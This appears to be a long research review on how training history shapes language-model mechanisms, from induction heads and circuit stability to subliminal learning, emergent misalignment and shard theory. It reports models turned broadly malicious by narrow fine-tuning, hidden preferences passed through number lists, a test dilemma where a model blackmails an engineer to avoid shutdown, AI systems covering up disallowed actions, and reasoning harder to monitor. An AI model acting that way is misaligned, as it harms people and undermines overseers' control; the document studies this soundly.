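Catruna and Radoi measured how much a repeated passage raised the log probability of the right token. With text visible on both sides of the mask, the two-layer diffusion models scored 4.39, compared with 3.46 for the ordinary transformers. When the nearby text was visible only to the left of the mask, the diffusion models scored 2.23, so their advantage came from the extra context rather than from a better form of induction.

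The basic induction algorithm and the types of head carried over from ordinary transformers to diffusion models, but the definition of induction had to include copying from later text. The same types of head formed the circuit in all six diffusion models that Catruna and Radoi analysed in detail, but the individual heads differed between training runs.

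## How seeds, training stages and fine-tuning change mechanisms

Training alone can change which heads make up a circuit, as it did in Catruna and Radoi's diffusion models. Researchers can measure such effects by holding the architecture fixed and varying the seed, the amount of training or the training regime.

### Components that appear on schedule

Trott followed one simple component, the head that attends to the previous token, through the training of 36 Pythia models. There were nine seeds in each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, each model read sentences from ten English stories, and Trott gave every head a score:

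score = average of A(i, i−1) over all tokens i except the first

Here A(i, i−1) is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to the token before it. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1.

Each model's highest score rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variance in their highest scores. In larger models, this score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The scores over time had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, compared with 0.95 between models of different sizes.

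The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes they tended only somewhat towards the middle layers. Trott did not disable any of them, so the results don't show that the heads matter equally in every model. Most of the measurements came from the first 1,000 steps, which leaves open what happens to such components later.

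### Heads that swap jobs

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through all 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. They used models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and four simple tasks, including indirect-object identification. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while the models were learning to identify indirect objects or just before.

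Individual heads sometimes lost their roles. In Pythia-160m, a head in layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, a head in layer 5 stopped promoting the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and a head in layer 11 took over. The model's performance stayed stable.

To check whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160m identifies indirect objects:

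1. Induction heads pass on information about the repeated name.
2. S-inhibition heads use it to direct the name-movers to the other name.
3. The name-movers copy that name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

At each checkpoint, they compared the effect of disabling the heads expected to perform a given step with that of disabling every head that could have contributed to it. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% at the last step. These shares did not change much when heads changed roles. They were also high in larger Pythia models, although those models used an additional type of head to detect the repeated name.

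This seems to conflict with Xu's finding that removing the name-movers from Pythia 1B slightly improved its accuracy. But Tigges and colleagues counted name-movers and copy-suppression heads together, and measured the heads' share of an effect, not whether the model could do the task without them. Their results suggest that the algorithm is stable within one model family, on tasks that even small models can learn. They warn that harder tasks may allow more solutions.

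However, separately trained models don't become steadily more alike. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes an experiment by Fehlauer and colleagues that compared the next-token predictions of Pythia models trained with different seeds. After an initial phase in which the models learned little, their predictions converged rapidly, diverged, and then slowly converged again. The final convergence was weaker in smaller models. Trott found a similar pattern in models' preferences between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". Possibly, all models first learn simple word frequencies, then generalise in different ways, and the larger ones eventually come to model the language similarly. If so, how universal a mechanism looks may depend on at what point in training researchers compare the models.

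### One test score, many ways to generalise

The strongest evidence for path dependence in language models comes from cases where more than one solution fits the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small output classifier and in the order of the training examples.

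On new examples like those in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences that share words but not meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that scores 0% behaves as if a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words.

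The models varied mostly on one kind of test. They were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories, including some in which nearly all of them did well. Seeds mattered most where a shortcut and a better rule gave similar results on the training task, as with the bracket networks.

The models that generalised well also seem to differ internally from those that did not. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups occupy separate basins (regions of weight space with low training loss). This suggests that the groups learned different solutions, although it does not identify the circuits that implement them.

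In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the researcher Naomi Saphra argued that small events early in training can push a model in a direction from which it cannot recover. The BERT copies had identical pretraining, so models can also diverge during a short final stage. Saphra added that some structures in a finished network may be left over from an earlier stage. In image classifiers, some neurons respond to only one class of picture, such as cats. The classifiers performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from developing, even though the neurons look essential.

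### Subliminal learning

The effect of a dataset can also depend on the weights a network has when training on it begins. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then use the rest to fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

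Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights, and they offered a mathematical reason why a shared start should help. In a simplified version, the teacher and student both start from weights θ, and the teacher acquires its preference through a small change Δ. Let J describe how the outputs on a list of numbers respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

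δ = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

A toy network with two weights, u and v, both initially 0, shows why the starting point matters. The network's preference for cats is u, and its output on number lists is u + v. Training one copy, the teacher, on cats raises its u to 1, which raises its number output to 1. A student that starts from the same point and learns to match this output raises both weights equally, to 0.5, so its preference for cats rises to 0.5. In a student with a different starting point, the same weights could have other effects, and its preference for cats might be u − v. Matching the numbers would again raise both weights to 0.5, but its preference for cats would stay at 0.

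*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the requirement mechanistically, arguing that the teacher and student must share the structures that turn a bias into a shift in the numbers, or the student cannot recover the same bias from that shift. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this from inside the networks. Researchers biased the teacher by adding a vector to its activations at certain layers, and part of that vector later appeared in the student's activations at the same layers.

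### How much a common starting point matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the things that two copies of a model share. They trained students under many settings, along with control students that learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column below shows how much the animal's probability rose in a typical successful run, relative to a matched control.

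| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfers succeeded more often than chance would explain in every row, so they do not require shared starting weights. Sharing those weights made a large difference in Pythia, but sharing both the weights and the order of the data made a larger one. Among OLMo models, sharing the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing the training text. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

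Tang and colleagues also found that some publicly released Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, which is a problem for earlier comparisons of this kind. They therefore trained two replacements.

In some models, how often each number appeared was enough to transmit much of the preference. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, transfer between copies of the same model kept 40–92% of its strength in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Separately trained models may associate some numbers with some animals in similar ways, which would explain the weak transfer between them.

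Teaching and learning ability also developed separately during pretraining. Pythia-160M's 85,000-step checkpoint passed its preference to later checkpoints more effectively than it acquired one from them. Weak transfer between two models can therefore come from a poor teacher, a poor student or both, so it does not directly measure how similar their mechanisms are.

In a second set of experiments, the students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, including those for animal names, instead of its numbers. Copies of the same model then had no consistent advantage. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced the effect, and almost eliminated it when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M. This kind of transfer between models thus seems to rely largely on explicit information about animals, and much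 less on shared internal structure.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues observed it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model. In Nief's experiments, the preference also depended on context. One student named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 13% without a system prompt. Most of the effect came from changes to early MLP layers at a single word of that prompt, "Qwen".

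### Fine-tuning and existing circuits

Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that already has many mechanisms, so it might adjust these or build new ones. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. In their task, the model reads where seven objects are, as in "The apple is in Box F", and then says what one box contains. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task in the original Llama-7B. They then replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, both in that model and in three fine-tuned versions of Llama, keeping the same 72 heads each time.

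| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only Llama's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0–1%. This design tests the same heads in every model, unlike a comparison of edge lists.

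The heads also did the same jobs. Some worked out the position of the right object in the text, others passed this position on, and a final group fetched the object there. In all four models, patching in activations from a prompt whose answer was the third object tended to make the model name the third object in the current prompt.

The two models trained on arithmetic needed more than the original circuit to reach their full accuracy. Their own circuits had 175 heads, including nearly all of Llama's, and the additional heads had the same functions as the old ones. To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama. Copying only the fetching heads' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models.

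These activations worked in Llama without translation, whereas McCann had to rotate activations between models from different seeds. Fine-tuned models keep the original's coordinates, which makes accounts of their mechanisms much easier to carry over. But the experiment covers only one ability, which Llama already had and which none of the fine-tuning targeted directly. Training on a new skill might still create a new circuit.

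### Reinforcement learning and the timing of reasoning steps

Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) investigated this question by studying the internals of nine models that reason at length before answering. Developers had trained four of them with reinforcement learning, four to imitate a stronger model's answers, and one with both methods.

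The team compared each model with the base model it came from:

1. A small sparse autoencoder sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 types.
2. For each type, the team trained a steering vector that made the base model produce that kind of step.
3. The base model then answered mathematics problems. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the autoencoder identified the type of step the reasoning model was taking, and the team applied the matching vector.

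They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this removed:

recovery = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base)

For the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, recovery averaged about 76%, even though the team steered only 5–12% of tokens. For the other five, it averaged about 11%. Two of the comparisons used the same 32-billion-parameter base model, which scored 61% on the MATH500 problem set. Steering it to resemble the version trained with reinforcement learning raised its score to 82%, while that version itself scored 96%. Steering it to resemble the version trained by imitation raised its score only to 66%, while that version itself scored 98%.

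In two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, choosing step types at random reduced recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. Steering the base model with random vectors made it perform worse than no steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches it new ones.

The first half of this conclusion has better support, though the steering vectors were trained on the reasoning models' tokens and so may have added information that the base models lacked. The two larger models trained with reinforcement learning may also have developed new mechanisms, since their recovery on harder problems was only 49–60%. The low recovery for imitation might only mean that the method failed to find suitable vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

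In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a single model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all 13 checkpoints, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout. Most of the change involved about ten features, and it was more than four times as large in a late layer as in an early one. The features that became stronger mostly concerned layout, such as the start of a new step or the marks around a formula.

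When answers had to follow the required format, adding these features' directions to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. When format did not matter, adding them made much less difference. The early gains therefore came largely from presenting answers in a form the grading program could read. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's reasoning.

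Even then, the ability may not have been new. Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning, but the original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Similarly, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that small models became better during reinforcement learning on noughts and crosses at using information already in the prompt, not at reasoning beyond it.

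Studies of behaviour are more divided. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), about two-thirds of the studies it reviewed mainly reported better accuracy on the first attempt. The other third reported that models could solve more problems when allowed many attempts, which is better evidence of new abilities. These gains appeared most reliably on multi-step tasks whose results could be checked exactly, and where the original model sometimes came close to succeeding. The comparisons of model internals used fairly small models and mostly mathematics problems that the base models could sometimes solve, so they may have missed the conditions in which new mechanisms form.

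### Path dependence in mechanisms and in values

The course of training can change a model's mechanisms without changing its behaviour. For example, when the name-mover role moves from one attention head to another, a list of important heads becomes outdated, but the model still gives the same answers. Such changes are therefore not evidence that a model's values depend on the course of training.

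If reinforcement learning mainly changes when a model uses its existing mechanisms, two models could have the same circuits and still make different choices. A researcher who compared only the circuits would miss the difference that matters for values.

The fine-tuned BERT models and subliminal learning fit shard theory's claim about path dependence more closely, because in both cases the training history changed behaviour. However, the BERT models had no goals and differed only in their rules for judging sentences. Subliminal learning involves something like a preference, since training on the same list of numbers can make one model favour cats and leave another almost unchanged. But naming a favourite animal is a much weaker sign of a value than pursuing a goal across many situations, as the maze agents did.

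The fine-tuning results also suggest that path dependence may differ between stages of training. All of Llama's fine-tuned versions kept its circuit for tracking objects, so fine-tuning had little influence on the basic method. Pretraining may have had a large influence, since it produced that circuit. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining with several seeds, fine-tune each model in the same way, and compare the resulting circuits and outputs.

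## Testing the shard account in language models

Subliminal learning can make a language model name cats as its favourite animal, but this does not show that the model contains a shard. For that, researchers would need to find a computation inside the model that passes three tests, one for each part of the definition:

- **Context:** the computation is active in some situations and inactive in others.
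- **Influence:** changing it changes what the model does, while similar changes elsewhere in the network do not.
- **History:** past reinforcement strengthened it.

The influence test was the only one that the maze agent's cheese channels clearly passed. In language models, the history test also depends on what counts as reinforcement. Supervised fine-tuning counts under Udell's broad reading but not under the original one, which includes only training on rewards.

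### From mazes to prompts

Later in 2023, Turner and several colleagues adapted the subtraction used to make the maze agent's cheese vector to GPT-2 XL, a language model. They took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", in place of mazes with and without cheese. They then added this difference to the model's activations while it continued some other text. This shifted the continuations towards the first prompt without changing the model's weights.

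This is evidence only of influence. The researchers decided when to add the vector, so the experiment could not show in which contexts the model uses that direction on its own. GPT-2 XL also fails the strict form of the history test, because its developers trained it to predict text and did not use rewards.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

A better candidate for a shard came from work on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

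Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each dataset had 6,000 questions with incorrect answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned.

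To find what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding any of the ten to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the misaligned models improved their behaviour.

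The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. It activates on the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and on chat prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm.

The toxic persona feature clearly passes the influence test. It also seems to pass the context test, but almost any sparse autoencoder feature would, since these features are inactive on most inputs. The change after fine-tuning is more informative. The feature became more active on test prompts unrelated to villains or the training data, so training had widened the range of contexts in which it was active.

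The evidence on history is good under the broad reading. Wang and colleagues trained models on varying mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. The feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% incorrect answers, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code, so training strengthened the feature even in models whose tests showed no change in behaviour.

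The experiment most relevant to the strict reading used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. It too became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes adopted another persona, such as a "bad boy". The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, whereas safety training had made no meaningful difference in the supervised experiments. This difference fits the point that an agent must produce a behaviour before reward can strengthen it, since a model without safety training probably produces bad answers more readily. But the team's evidence about the ten features comes from GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning. No single experiment identified a feature, showed its influence and traced its growth to rewards.

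The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Thirty-five small training steps on secure code lowered the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on good health advice lowered it to 0.5%. This fits poorly with the claim that values depend strongly on the course of training, at least for changes this recent. However, some effects of the earlier training persisted. At the end of retraining, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The general change in character can therefore be reversed while some of the narrow habit remains, as one would expect if different computations produce them.

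### Whether persona features recur across models

A feature in GPT-4o might be peculiar to that model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice about the same subject, which was medicine, law or security. For each autoencoder feature, they then computed

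Δ = average activation after harmful training − average activation after harmless training

A feature that became more active only because both datasets were about medicine would have a Δ near zero. Δ is therefore a better history test than a comparison before and after training, because it isolates the effect of the harmful answers.

Harmful training made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned, depending on the model and subject, compared with at most 0.5% after harmless training. Most of the 200 features with the highest Δ in each model had no obvious connection with misalignment, and many concerned the structure of a conversation. But in all four models, they included features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round safety training), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity became weaker.

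Vetter and colleagues selected 126 promising features and added each one to a well-behaved model. They counted a feature's effect only at strengths where at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. Twenty-five features caused misalignment:

| Model | Features tried | Features that worked | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
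| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

As a control, the team steered three of the models with random features, 50 per model, from the same lists of 200. At their best steering strengths, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. The influence is therefore specific to certain features, though most of the selected ones also had little effect.

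The history and influence tests often disagreed. How much training had strengthened a feature (its Δ) did not predict how much misalignment the feature caused. A feature could also cause misalignment in the original model without being responsible for it in the misaligned copies. Subtracting one feature from the misaligned copies of Gemma 2 reduced their misaligned answers to about 1% on all three subjects, but subtracting the feature that had caused the most misalignment in the original Gemma 2 did not work across subjects. Neither did subtracting Qwen's strongest feature. A model may have many features that could make it misbehave and rely on only a few of them.

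These results suggest that similar kinds of persona feature recur across model families, but they don't show that the features lie along the same directions. The models have different internal coordinates and the team used a separate autoencoder for each, so they could match features only by their apparent meaning. They also searched automatically generated descriptions for themes that earlier researchers had reported, which makes some agreement likely. The strongest feature differed from model to model. On Trott's axes of correspondence, this is at most functional similarity.

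The same ten features worked in GPT-4o models fine-tuned on different subjects. This agreement is less surprising because the models all started from the same weights, and fine-tuning usually preserves a model's internal coordinates.

### Learned characters as a rival explanation

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in terms of characters. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious and sarcastic ones, who are more likely than a careful assistant to give bad advice about cars. When developers fine-tune the model on bad car advice, gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss by making the model more like those speakers. The model then also picks up their other traits, including a willingness to recommend robbing a bank.

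Shard theory does not predict this breadth so readily. Training on bad car advice should strengthen the computations that produced it, mainly in similar situations. A shard theorist could reasonably reply that every test question shares a context with the training data, because in each case an assistant is answering a user. But someone could have given the same kind of reply if the model had misbehaved only when asked about vehicles, so the theory would need to specify in advance which situations count as similar.

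Vetter and colleagues looked for the characters' origins by searching a million web documents for those that most activated 23 of the harmful features. They found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation, along with sarcastic opinion pieces. This evidence is correlational, and the documents came from a public collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data.

Fine-tuning on such documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases but did not reliably cause misalignment. Even after the team cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable questions, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random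 documents produced 4.0% misalignment in the same model. Strengthening a feature is therefore not enough to change behaviour as one might expect from the history test.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. On this view, artificial dialogues do this efficiently because the assistant speaks in them. But they did not separate the effect of the dialogue format from that of machine-written prose, so either could be responsible.

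Researchers could compare the two accounts by checking whether traits change together. If training selects whole characters, a model that becomes more willing to break the law should also acquire the other traits of a lawbreaking character. If each trait has its own history of reinforcement, training should be able to change one trait without changing the others. The results from GPT-4o fall between these predictions. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. These results could mean that a model blends several characters, or that it has many partly independent dispositions.

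The accounts may be compatible. A persona feature could be a computation that pretraining created and later reinforcement strengthened, which is close to Pope's view that prediction supplies most of a language model's cognition and reinforcement directs it. But the persona account does not extend to the maze agent, which learned only from mazes and rewards and so had no characters to imitate. If language models get their dispositions mainly by imitating characters in text, similar behaviour in the two kinds of network could have different causes.

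### How far alignment training spreads

Developers want good behaviour to spread as widely as the bad behaviour did in these experiments. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas that tempt an AI system to act unethically. In one, the model learns from a company's emails that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail the engineer.

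The team first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resists temptation. Average misconduct across three kinds of dilemma fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this data.

A very different dataset did equally well with 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as many. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader test of misbehaviour. Training on the dilemmas themselves carried over less well. Claude Sonnet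 4.5, which received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Training on text in which the assistant doesn't speak can also help. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could end up with different values after identical alignment fine-tuning if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. This is a form of path dependence, although the models' histories differed in their training documents rather than their rewards.

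More recent incidents show that alignment training still does not prevent all harmful behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The incidents alone do not show whether good behaviour failed to carry over to new situations or the training failed for some other reason.

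If context activates shards, training should work best in situations like those it covered, and Kutasov and colleagues found several signs of this. When Claude 4 was trained, nearly all of Anthropic's training environments against harmful behaviour were ordinary chats. The resulting models behaved well in chats but less well when they had tools and could act on their own. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats made misconduct in the dilemmas fall faster, even though the model had no reason to use the tools. Sonnet 4 also behaved much better in one dilemma when the AI system in it was called Claude than when it had another name.

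The researchers changed the training and measured the effects. Their results are strong evidence that training history matters, but they did not identify a shard, because they did not locate a computation that was active in one context and inactive in another. Their explanation is closer to the account based on characters. They suggest that where safety training leaves gaps, the model treats the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AI systems do in fiction. A model called Claude is more likely to stay in the character that its developers trained.

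Narrow generalisation alone does not favour shard theory over simpler explanations. A network that had only memorised responses to certain kinds of prompt would also behave well in familiar contexts and badly in others. Memorisation is a less natural explanation for the success of the advice dataset, but that success also conflicts with the simplest version of the shard account, in which training has the most effect in situations that most resemble it. The advice and the dilemmas had ethical reasoning in common, so a shard theorist might treat that reasoning as the relevant context. To test this, researchers could look for a feature that tracks such reasoning, check whether both kinds of training strengthen it, and see whether removing it brings the misconduct back.

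### Whether the account survives more capable models

Reasoning models write out chains of thought, which seem to show more directly how they make decisions. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* began with a request to re-evaluate the theory's nine theses on this basis. The critic who thought shard theory describes current language models fairly well accepted two of its main conclusions about them, that they do not maximise any single quantity and that they do not treat reward as their goal.

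The critic objected that neither conclusion need hold for more capable systems. People rarely pursue reward itself, but this may be partly because their intelligence is limited, and some people organise their lives around excitement or pleasure. A smarter network could form an accurate concept of reward, whereas a simpler one represents only the things that usually accompany it. Reflection could also resolve the competition between a system's goals, leaving one goal or a stable combination that the system maximises. On this view, shard theory describes animals better than adult humans, and developers who rely on it could fail to anticipate an abrupt change as their models improve.

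Shard theory's fifth thesis predicts that strategic shards will take control. Another participant was unsure whether the theory is meant to still apply after that or to describe only an intermediate stage. If it describes only a stage, the critic and the theory's defenders may agree about what models will eventually become, and disagree mainly about when that will happen and how much the models' earlier training will still matter when it does.

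The experiments on emergent misalignment cannot settle this. They show that reward can change a model's general character, but a model that gives bad advice because of a persona feature may have no concept of reward. To settle it, researchers would have to follow models of increasing ability through reinforcement learning and check whether a representation of reward comes to control their choices in more and more contexts.

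Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model's activations might therefore contain a coherent plan, or a conflict between shards, that doesn't appear in its text.

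Turner has acknowledged that little of shard theory had been confirmed when most of the discussion took place. Turner said the writing on it never got past introductory material, partly because further theoretical work seemed less important. Turner had not yet confirmed even the basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards for different situations, and turned to experiments instead. Turner's later evidence for this suspicion came from the maze agent, not from a language model.

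One proposal for making the history test more exact is to train a sparse autoencoder on the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's weights, instead of on the model's activations. Each feature would then stand for a pattern shared by many updates, and so for a group of similar reinforcement events. Researchers could call that pattern a shard and check when the corresponding computation is active and what it does. The main practical obstacle is that a list of changes to all of a model's weights is far longer than the activation vectors usually used to train autoencoders.
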